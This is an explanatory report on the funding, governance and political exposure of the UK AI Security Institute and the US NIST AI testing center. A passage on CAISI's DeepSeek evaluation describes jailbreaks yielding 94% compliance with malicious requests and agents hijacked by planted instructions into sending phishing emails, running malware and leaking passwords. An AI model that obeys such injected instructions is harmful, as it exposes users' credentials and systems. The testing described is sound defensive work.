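# Public funding of government AI testing institutes and their exposure to politics

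## What government AI testing institutes do and who pays for them

A government AI testing institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a center within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before public release, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Taxpayers fund both institutes, and each is part of a government department.

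The UK and US institutes both date from 2023. In November of that year Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, where Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies agreed to voluntary safety testing, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. The UK institute followed from the summit. The US institute came out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed the same year, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Governments have since renamed both and moved one. Under a presidential order of September 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term in the US center's current name does not mean that it tests a new kind of machine.

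| Name | In use | Host |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2023 to February 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Since February 2025 | DSIT; the government announced a move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 |
| US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | 2023 to June 2025 | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce |
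| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | NIST, Department of Commerce |

The British move was part of a wider reorganization. The government divided DSIT's functions among other departments and brought AI strategy and the institute to the center of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

### From access to results

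Testing institutes have to negotiate with developers for access to unreleased models, because no law obliges developers to provide it. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated theirs, so all five major US developers took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment after release, and research.

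Developers frequently give the center a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A public chatbot refuses most requests for help with a weapon, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers can measure that capability directly when the model doesn't refuse, then test the normal version to measure how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards.

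NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which it lists as "demonstrable risks". Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

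Most of those results never reached the public, but one that did illustrates the method. In autumn 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standardized sets of tasks with a scoring rule. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's release on the work, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a form of prompt that gets round a model's refusals. The American reference models complied with 8%. The evaluators also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, by planting malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built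 on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators have to check every step. This takes more staff time per model, and there is still no standard procedure for it.

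The institutes then send their results to the developer, who may or may not fix the weaknesses, and to other parts of government. Some results are published, either in the institute's own reports or in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. According to NIST's news archive, the US and UK institutes jointly tested a model before its deployment, when both still had "safety" in their names.

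### What the institutes cannot do

An alarming test result does not oblige anyone to act. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the policy publication Transformer, observed that no federal official or AI company had a legal duty to listen to the center. The US Commerce Department did block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, that summer, but it used export controls, a separate legal power. The center appears to have tested one of them only days earlier. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

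President Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not change the center's powers. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, and a classified benchmark determines which models qualify. Under its third section, the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House finalized the framework for this voluntary testing in August but had still not made it public in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is unclear how free companies are to decline. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that the government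 is ready to apply pressure by other means.

Britain also relies on developers' consent. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters (*Britain says it is open to AI regulation*) that UK AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped being enough. Labour had promised more in opposition, when its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, wanted a statutory code that would force companies to share their test data (February 2024). By October 2026 Narayan was still appealing to developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, noted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his latest plans included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

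Consent can also lapse for reasons outside a tester's control. Narayan announced in the same month that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the testing had stopped because the Trump administration had blocked non-US testing bodies from accessing such models.

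### The budget terms

The US center's core funding comes from Congress, which must both authorize and appropriate it. An authorization law creates a program or sets how much it may receive, but does not provide the money. An appropriation law lets an agency spend money, normally for one fiscal year starting on 1 October. For example, the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million for the center. Even if the bill passed, the center could not spend any of that money until Congress also appropriated it.

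Appropriations laws fund large accounts, and the center is a small item within NIST's. Committees therefore use report language, which accompanies the bill, to explain how the agency should divide the account. If Congress has not passed a regular appropriation by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's rate. If it passes neither, most unfunded federal work stops in what is called a shutdown.

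British budgets run on a longer cycle. The Treasury sets each department's budget for several years in a Spending Review, and the host department funds UK AISI from that budget. Ministers can add money in the annual budget, as they did in October 2026 with a further £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

An institute's funding pays for work on its mandate, the official statement of what it should study and why. Congress has not written the mandate of the US center, CAISI, into law, so an administration can change it without a vote. The current mandate covers much more than dangerous capabilities. In a March presentation (NIST, 2026), three of CAISI's five focus areas concerned the spread of AI through the US economy, its adoption abroad and competition with China. Although CAISI is a technical body, its official tasks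 also include the diplomatic work of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

### Four points of political influence

A government can steer a testing institute without changing any test results, because it decides how much funding the institute gets and when, who runs it and under what instructions, and whether outsiders may read its findings.

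Funding determines how many models an institute can examine, and how thoroughly. The Associated Press put the allocation for the US center, CAISI, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer, which also counted a loan from a federal technology fund, put the gap at nearly six to one and found that UK AISI had more than three times the staff. It also noted that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Funding plausibly explains part of this difference, but that is unproven. UK AISI also has closer ties to other agencies, and developers choose what to include in their system cards.

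The timing of funding matters because developers, not testers, decide when a model is ready. An institute may have enough money for the year but be unable to hire or buy computing time in the month it needs to. The June order allows at most 30 days of early access, so a shutdown of a few weeks could use up most of the time for testing a model.

Control over people is more direct. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration, and had given up equity in the company and moved across the country for the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was acting as director. Staff can also get instructions from outside the formal chain of command. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently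 been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Information had earlier reported that three senior CAISI officials were moving to the White House, and a White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA carried the report as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A reorganization can unsettle staff even when it isn't meant as a judgment on their work. After the British government broke up DSIT, UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, as Raconteur reported in *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

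Permission to publish is the last step in the process, and a refusal can keep the results of all the earlier work from the public. According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The stop did not apply to all publications, since NIST has issued guidance on incident response under the center's newest name.

### Pressure without a threat, and the case for elected control

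The ministers who receive an institute's findings also influence its next budget and choose its leaders, and they have other aims for AI. The British government regards AI as a driver of growth and courts investment from the industry that UK AISI tests. In Washington, the center belongs to a department whose primary mission is economic growth, which Transformer noted could sometimes conflict with prioritizing safety. Even without threats or instructions, a director who hopes for more money next year has a reason to choose uncontroversial subjects, soften a summary or delay an awkward report. Such restraint leaves no written record, so outsiders can seldom prove it or rule it out.

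Praise can have the same effect. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the president's AI Action Plan and declared that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but anyone working at the center could see which kind of finding pleased the department. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press withheld their names to spare current staff from repercussions. This is evidence that people fear reprisals, but it does not show that any have happened. Critics in the same report feared that officials might alter or mute findings, but cited no case in which they had.

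Elected control is still legitimate, because whether a small team should spend its year on biological weapons, cyberattacks or Chinese models is a choice about public priorities that technical skill does not settle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center should focus on standards, NIST's traditional strength. Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, stressed the center's model evaluations and wanted it to have a mission that would outlast any one administration, MeriTalk reported. Voters can reward or punish either position. Narayan has argued more broadly that if the state has no meaningful control over the technologies a country depends on, its people have none either. OpenAI has likewise argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety. Some observers told the Associated Press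 that the White House link could also bring CAISI more prominence and money.

Deciding what an institute tests is different from changing or suppressing its results, but in practice the two can overlap. The AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, which is an open and defensible priority. If the same government withholds the center's results on American models, the public will get a lopsided picture even if every published figure is correct. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions publicly and were not doing so. He did not ask them to give up making those decisions.

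## How Congress funds the US center

Congress has never given the US center its own appropriation. It funds NIST's research account and uses report language to indicate roughly how much should go to AI and to the center. The White House budget office then controls when NIST can use the money, and NIST decides how to divide it.

### Fiscal 2026, from request to signature

The president starts each year's process by sending Congress a budget request, which Congress is free to ignore. In May 2025, five months before fiscal 2026 began, President Trump sent a request that would have cut federal science funding by billions of dollars, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). It would have cut NIST's funding by $325 million from its 2025 level, MeriTalk reported. Research and standards work would have lost $150 million of that, according to the Senate Appropriations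 Committee's *FY26 CJS Senate Bill Summary*.

The House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own bill. A House subcommittee rejected the cuts and proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than the year before. The Senate committee proposed $1.605 billion, including $1 billion for research, and reported its bill on 17 July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's report on its bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), came out on 12 September.

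Neither bill became law before the fiscal year began on 1 October. Leading appropriators from both parties negotiated a final package and released it in early January 2026. The House passed it on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January. President Trump signed it on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). By then, almost a third of the fiscal year had passed. The act provided $1.847 billion for NIST, including $1.249 billion for the research account.

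### A small item in a large account

NIST receives its regular appropriations through three accounts, which fund research, manufacturing programs and construction. The center's money comes from the research account, called Scientific and Technical Research and Services. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, explains that NIST now divides this account into seven new programs, one of which covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology.

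That program received $203.4 million in fiscal 2026, including $56 million for AI, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The tables don't list the center, but the accompanying text gives the center's existing base as $11 million, less than 1% of the research account.

The bills are even less detailed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) would give NIST $1 billion for research. It limits spending on official receptions to $5,000 and permits local transport for undergraduates on summer fellowships, but it does not mention AI or the center. Any amount the House committee set for the center would be in the accompanying report, number 119-652.

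### Floors, ceilings and report language

House and Senate negotiators gave the AI figures for fiscal 2026 in the joint explanatory statement, which describes their agreement. NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through CAISI, as the center was then called. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the passage.

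The negotiators asked NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, of which up to $10 million may go to the center. They set no minimum for the center, so NIST could give it $4 million, spend the other $51 million on different AI work, and still do what they asked.

The $55 million also pays for NIST's other work on AI, so it is not the center's budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, described the split correctly in an April letter to House appropriators, giving $55 million for AI at NIST, with $10 million of it for CAISI. In an earlier statement on its website, the group described NIST as receiving "up to" $55 million for AI, but that amount is a minimum.

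Inclusion in an explanatory statement does not by itself make either figure legally binding on NIST. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use in the statute, the agency may decide how to allocate it, even if committee reports contain instructions for spending it. The case concerned the Indian Health Service, which had stopped funding a program for disabled children although congressional committees had repeatedly expressed support for it.

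The same House bill for 2027 contains binding instructions for other spending, and a similar sentence would protect the center's share. The bill requires the Commerce Department's trade agency to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing antidumping and countervailing duties against China. It also sets aside $274.6 million of NIST's research account for earmarks, which are projects that individual members have requested for their districts. A table in the committee report lists the amount for each project, but the bill makes the table binding by referring to it and bars NIST from transferring the money to any other purpose.

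Agencies usually follow report language anyway, because the people who wrote it will also write next year's bill. Appropriations acts also require agencies to notify the committees before they shift significant sums between programs. These political and procedural constraints are weakest when an administration is willing to anger the appropriators, but they leave agencies some room even in ordinary years. NIST's figure of $11 million for the center is slightly above the negotiators' ceiling, and NIST does not explain the difference.

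### The figures since fiscal 2024

The table shows NIST's research account and the center's share of it in millions of dollars. Dashes mark amounts that the bills and committee summaries do not list separately.

| Fiscal year and stage | Research account | Research account without earmarks | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 enacted | 1,080.0 | 857.2 | Up to 10 |
| 2025 enacted | 857.2 | 857.2 | — |
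| 2026 request | About 707 | About 707 | — |
| 2026 House subcommittee | — (1,280 for all of NIST) | — | — |
| 2026 Senate committee | 1,000 | — | — |
| 2026 enacted | 1,249.2 | 843.9 | Up to 10 |
| 2027 request | 729.2 | 729.2 | 27 |
| 2027 House committee | 1,000.0 | 725.4 | — |
| 2027 Senate draft | — (1,100 for all of NIST) | — | — |

The fiscal 2026 request figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the $150 million cut from the 2025 level. Federal Budget IQ's comparison with the enacted amount implies a request of about $757 million instead.

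Congress set no figure for the center in fiscal 2025 because it did not pass a regular appropriation. It extended the previous year's funding in a stopgap law, removed the earmarks, and issued no new explanatory statement with instructions on AI.

Congress increased the account by $392 million between 2025 and 2026, but $405.3 million of the 2026 total was for earmarks. The money left for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13.3 million, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST budget and policy officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST spread the loss unevenly, raising its AI line from $51 million to $56 million and adding $28 million for quantum science while cutting basic measurement work by almost $57 million.

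The House bill for 2027 repeats the pattern. It provides $1 billion for the research account, well above the president's request of $729.2 million, but without earmarks the total is $3.8 million less than he requested. NIST would have to take any increase for the center from that smaller sum, leaving less for its other laboratories. The full House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

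The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), came much later. It is dated 12 November, more than a month into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. A summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and includes AI among the fields the money supports, but does not mention the center. Congress had already passed a stopgap law by late September, according to the law firm Steptoe's appropriations newsletter, *The Topline* (2026). Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that in late November Congress had still not agreed on overall spending levels for the year.

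### What the administration asked for in 2027

The center was the only part of NIST for which the administration requested a program increase. The president's budget would cut the agency's total funding by 54%, end federal support for a network that helps small manufacturers, and reduce funding for quantum science and biotechnology by about a third. It would give the center another $16.1 million and 34 positions, bringing its funding to $27 million. Gates and Szakal put that total at $28 million. They appear to have counted the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget line as the center's, including about $1 million for inflation.

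About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems to identify their capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats. Another $5 million would fund research and published evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This second purpose is broader than safety testing, and its wording comes from the administration's political program. If the center accepted the money, it would have to show Congress that it was pursuing both purposes.

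Salaries and benefits would take only about $5.1 million of the $16.1 million in the first year, partly because NIST assumes the new positions would be vacant for a quarter of that year. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment, and communications and utilities.

NIST also told Congress in April 2026 that, with the increase, the center would aim to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the center would aim for four, rising to five. Two months later, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, so Congress could fund the full increase and still not get any of the reports.

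### From enactment to spending

After an appropriation is signed into law, the center cannot use the money until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, apportions it. OMB divides the appropriation into portions, usually by quarter or by project, and may attach conditions to them. Federal employees break the law if they commit more than OMB has released.

NIST's director must also prepare a spending plan under the fiscal 2026 act, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement*. The plan shows how NIST will divide the account. NIST submits it for review within the executive branch, which Gates and Szakal list as a separate stage in the budget timeline. The center's share becomes a specific amount at this point, because neither the act nor OMB's apportionment of a lump sum has to specify it.

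NIST can then obligate the money, which means committing it through a salary, a contract or an order for computing time, though payment may come much later. Obligations are a better guide than appropriations to how much work an agency was able to start. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but obligated only $38.2 million, or about 75%. It obligated 97% of its appropriation for quantum science and 98% for biotechnology.

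NIST does not say why the AI line lagged. Congress did not pass the full-year funding law until March 2025, and in June the administration renamed the center and gave it new priorities. Late funding and uncertainty about the center's work could both have slowed hiring and contracts. OMB might also have released funds late, although the figures alone cannot show this. The AI line covers other NIST teams too, so the figures do not show how much of the shortfall was the center's.

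NIST carried $81 million in unspent money from its research account into fiscal 2026. It planned to obligate $70 million for AI that year, $14 million more than Congress had newly provided.

### The repayable $10 million

The center has also drawn on a federal loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help agencies replace old computer systems and improve security without waiting for the next appropriation. An agency proposes a project to a board of government technology officials. If the board approves, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, transfers the money in installments as the project meets its milestones. The agency agrees to repay some or all of it, normally within five years.

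Under President Biden, the fund awarded what was then the US AISI a repayable $10 million, as much as Congress had suggested for the institute for a full year. The award required no new appropriation. But a loan is a poor substitute for a regular budget, because it pays for a project once, while testers need salaries and computing time every year, and it must be repaid from future budgets. If the center had to repay $2 million a year from an allocation of $10 million, a fifth of its annual budget would go to work it had already done.

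The loan also complicates comparisons with the British budget, because Transformer counted it while the Associated Press used only the annual allocation. NIST's 2025 accounts include a $4.3 million transfer from GSA "for IT modernization". This could be an installment of the loan, but NIST does not connect it with the center.

### Delay, withholding and cancellation

Presidents have sometimes refused to spend money that Congress appropriated. After President Nixon did so on a large scale, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which allows two kinds of withholding. A president may defer spending for limited reasons, such as preparing for contingencies or saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he dislikes the program. He may also ask Congress to rescind, or cancel, an appropriation, and may withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session while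 Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass a rescission law in that time, he must release the money.

A rescission needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. One party can therefore cancel money that both parties agreed to provide. Republicans did this in July 2025, when they rescinded about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

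In August 2025 President Trump bypassed Congress by requesting the rescission of $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before Congress's 45-day review period ended. This maneuver is known as a pocket rescission, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considers it illegal. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the administration to keep withholding the funds while the litigation continued.

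NIST's research money is less exposed to a pocket rescission because it does not normally expire at the end of the fiscal year. For example, NIST carried over $81 million from 2025. The House bill for 2027 would make the research money "available until expended". If OMB held back the center's money in August, NIST could still use it after 1 October, but the delay could prevent the center from testing a model before release.

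The Impoundment Control Act protects NIST's research account more than it protects the center. Congress appropriates a lump sum for NIST's research, and NIST generally complies with the act if it spends that sum on research. It could cut the center to $3 million and spend the rest of the center's money in other laboratories without withholding anything from the account. Appropriators could object that NIST had ignored their report language, but GAO would probably have no impoundment to report. An administration that wanted to shrink the center would therefore have little reason to attempt a rescission, because it could make the cut with less publicity through a revised spending plan.

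### What a flat $10 million shows

Congress suggested up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2024, when Biden was president, and again in fiscal 2026, under Trump. A stopgap covered fiscal 2025, and appropriators made no new decision about the center that year.

Those two decisions are good evidence that the center has survived. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind it, and Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress provided for it again in 2026. The administration then asked to more than double the center's budget while proposing deep cuts to most of NIST. The center also has broad support. The 26 signatories of the April letter included AI safety groups, universities, a software industry association and the business software company Workday. They based their case mainly on American competitiveness and the president's AI Action Plan. OpenAI has separately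 asked for more money for the center.

There is also good evidence of neglect. The same amount buys less each year as wages and prices rise, and the center's workload has grown much faster than either, as more developers take part and the center has to test agents as well as chatbots. Appropriators set a maximum for the center's funding when they could have set a minimum. NIST could have used its discretion over a lump sum to give the center substantially more, but did not. The request for 2027 came only after Congress had settled the 2026 budget.

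Neglect explains the center's low funding better than hostility does. A government that wanted to punish the center could have given it nothing, because an "up to" instruction sets no minimum. But low funding makes the center easier to control, even if nobody intended that. With $10 million, it cannot absorb the loss of a contract or a few senior staff, and it depends on goodwill for any additional money. The proposed increase would relieve the shortage but also give the administration more influence over what the center works on.

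### What the new Congress can change

The members elected in November 2026 take their seats on 3 January 2027. If the outgoing Congress passes a full-year appropriation before then, that will settle the center's budget until October. If it passes another short stopgap, the new members will inherit the unfinished bills and can rewrite them.

Democratic majorities in the new Congress could choose the committee chairs and draft the bills. Their most useful change would be to move the center's amount from report language into the act and replace "up to" with "not less than". The law would then require NIST to spend the money on the center, and GAO could treat a refusal as an impoundment. Democrats could also attach conditions, such as a ban on using NIST funds to suppress completed evaluations. If the president requested a rescission, they could decline to pass it, and he would have to release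 the money after 45 days.

Conditions in appropriations laws can have some effect on this administration. Congress used the September 2026 stopgap to temporarily block a rule that would have given political appointees more power over federal grants. After reports that President Trump planned an executive order creating a political board for medical research grants, leading appropriators argued, among other objections, that it would circumvent this provision. The White House dropped the order within days, according to Steptoe.

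A majority cannot do most of this alone, because an appropriations bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has to fund the Commerce Department, so Democrats could insist on a provision for the center as part of a larger deal, but they would have to prioritize it over other demands. Some Republicans might help, since Representative Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, which would authorize $20 million a year, advanced from the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

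Congress also cannot run the center. The administration chooses its director, OMB apportions its money and NIST writes its spending plan. But committee chairs can demand documents and call officials to testify. Members began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported, but it was still not publishing it in November.

The first budget that the new Congress will handle from start to finish is for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Federal agencies were already preparing their proposals for that year in September 2026, and these go to OMB before Congress sees anything. President Trump will decide how much to request for the center, and he will still be in office to sign or veto the bill Congress passes.

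## How the UK government funds the AI Security Institute

The Spending Review gives UK AISI much earlier notice of its budget than the US center gets, but little more legal protection. Parliament approves a total for the host department each year, and MPs never vote on the institute's own budget.

### From a taskforce to a budget line

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of start-up funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers promised to continue its 2024/25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The £100 million was not an annual budget, so comparing it with later yearly figures does not show that funding fell.

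The institute's yearly funding is clear only from 2025/26. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million from a research and development (R&D) budget of £13.9 billion and called this "continued investment". But in a memorandum to Parliament in February 2026, DSIT (2026) recorded no R&D spending by the institute in 2024/25, on the grounds that the institute dated from the start of 2025/26. The institute had existed since 2023, so DSIT probably gave it a separate line in the accounts in April 2025, having previously counted its costs under a broader heading. The accounts therefore do not show whether £66 million was more or less than the institute had spent the year before.

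### The Spending Review

In a Spending Review, the Treasury negotiates with each department and sets two main spending limits, one for day-to-day costs and one for capital, which usually means lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and capital budgets up to 2029/30 (UK government, 2025).

British government accounts treat R&D as capital because its value lasts beyond the year the state pays for it. The institute's allocation is R&D money, so DSIT could give a figure for 2029/30 even though the Treasury had not yet set day-to-day budgets for that year. The label is a little misleading, since capital money can also pay staff. Until 2026, for example, DSIT paid the UK Space Agency's corporate staff from its capital budget.

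Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the results of the spending review in June 2025. UK AISI was to get £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's program for developing and using AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, DSIT (2025) divided the £240 million into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. This is the institute's total budget for those four years, though an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, lists the £240 million next to an annual budget of about £66 million, which could suggest that the institute gets both.

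DSIT says in a footnote that the institute's funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". But £60 million is 9% less than £66 million before inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices (£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴), which is 16% below £66 million. With inflation at 3%, the gap would be 19%.

The table shows the October 2025 plan in millions of pounds, assuming 2% inflation.

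| Financial year | Planned budget | Value in 2025/26 prices | Budget needed to match £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 68.7 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 70.0 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 71.4 |

To keep the buying power it had in 2025/26, the institute would have needed about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than DSIT planned. It could maintain its operations on less if some of its 2025/26 spending was on one-off purchases, but DSIT does not mention any.

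Of the nine bodies and programs that DSIT listed, only UK AISI and the British contribution to EU programs would get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT planned to raise the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. The National Measurement System, which does work similar to that of NIST's laboratories, would rise from £130 million to £145 million. DSIT's total R&D budget was growing faster than inflation, so a general cut to research funding does not explain the institute's cut.

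### What Parliament votes on

The government asks Parliament for each year's money in the Main Estimate, and revises the request in a Supplementary Estimate toward the end of the year. Because the financial year starts on 1 April, before MPs approve the Main Estimate, they vote an advance beforehand so that departments can keep working. MPs can reduce or reject a request, though they almost never do, and they cannot increase it.

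Parliament votes on DSIT's limits for day-to-day and capital spending, two further limits for costs that are harder to predict, and the cash the department needs. The institute's £60 million is about 0.4% of the £15.2 billion capital limit for 2026/27. DSIT (2026) divides the money among a few broad headings in its memorandum on the Main Estimate. AI comes under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", along with broadband and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

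DSIT gives the institute's £60 million figure only in a separate R&D table, which the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asks it to provide. According to the memorandum, the information in this table "does not represent a firm spending commitment". The figure is therefore no more binding than the $10 million for the US center in Congress's explanatory statement. But members of Congress negotiate the US figure, whereas DSIT chooses the British one and then informs MPs. An MP who wants more money for the institute can question ministers but cannot propose an amendment to provide it.

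### Changes during the year

The institute gained from this flexibility in its first year as a separate budget line. By February 2026, DSIT had raised its 2025/26 budget from £66 million to £69 million. DSIT gave no reason, as it only explains changes of more than 10%. The budget for 2026/27 was £60 million, a cut of 13% from the final 2025/26 figure. DSIT said only that the decrease was "in line with the Spending Review settlement".

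Other research budgets changed much more in 2025/26. The Office for Life Sciences' budget fell from £129 million to £22 million because DSIT transferred £43 million to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and most of the rest to the national research funding agency. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, gained £54 million, mainly to cover a late payment for a supercomputer. DSIT made these administrative changes without needing a separate parliamentary vote on each program.

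DSIT's October 2025 plan describes its figures as "a guide". The department reserves the right to move money between years, reuse unspent program money, and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". These are sensible powers for managing a large research budget, but they leave the department to judge whether the institute's results are worth the money. A minister who disliked the institute's findings could use the same powers to shrink it, though there is no evidence that any minister has done so.

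UK AISI's budget for 2026/27 is not ring-fenced, so DSIT can divert money from it without asking the Treasury. A ring fence would give the institute some protection, because a department needs the Treasury's permission to spend savings from a ring-fenced budget on something else. DSIT's ring-fenced budgets for that year include depreciation and £49.8 million for Sovereign AI, a government unit that invests in British AI companies. This does not mean that the government values AI companies above AI testing, since the Treasury has separate accounting rules for loans and shares.

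### The extra £120 million

Reeves's successor, John Healey, included the extra £120 million in his first Budget, on 28 October 2026. The sum equals half of the institute's four-year settlement.

The amount this adds each year depends on how the Treasury spreads the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £23 million over three years for a new AI Economics Institute, but gives UK AISI's money as a single sum. If that sum also covers three years, from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the institute will have £100 million a year. After 2% inflation, its budget in 2029/30 would be 40% above the 2025/26 allocation instead of 16% below it. If most of the money comes early, the institute could hire people it can't afford to keep.

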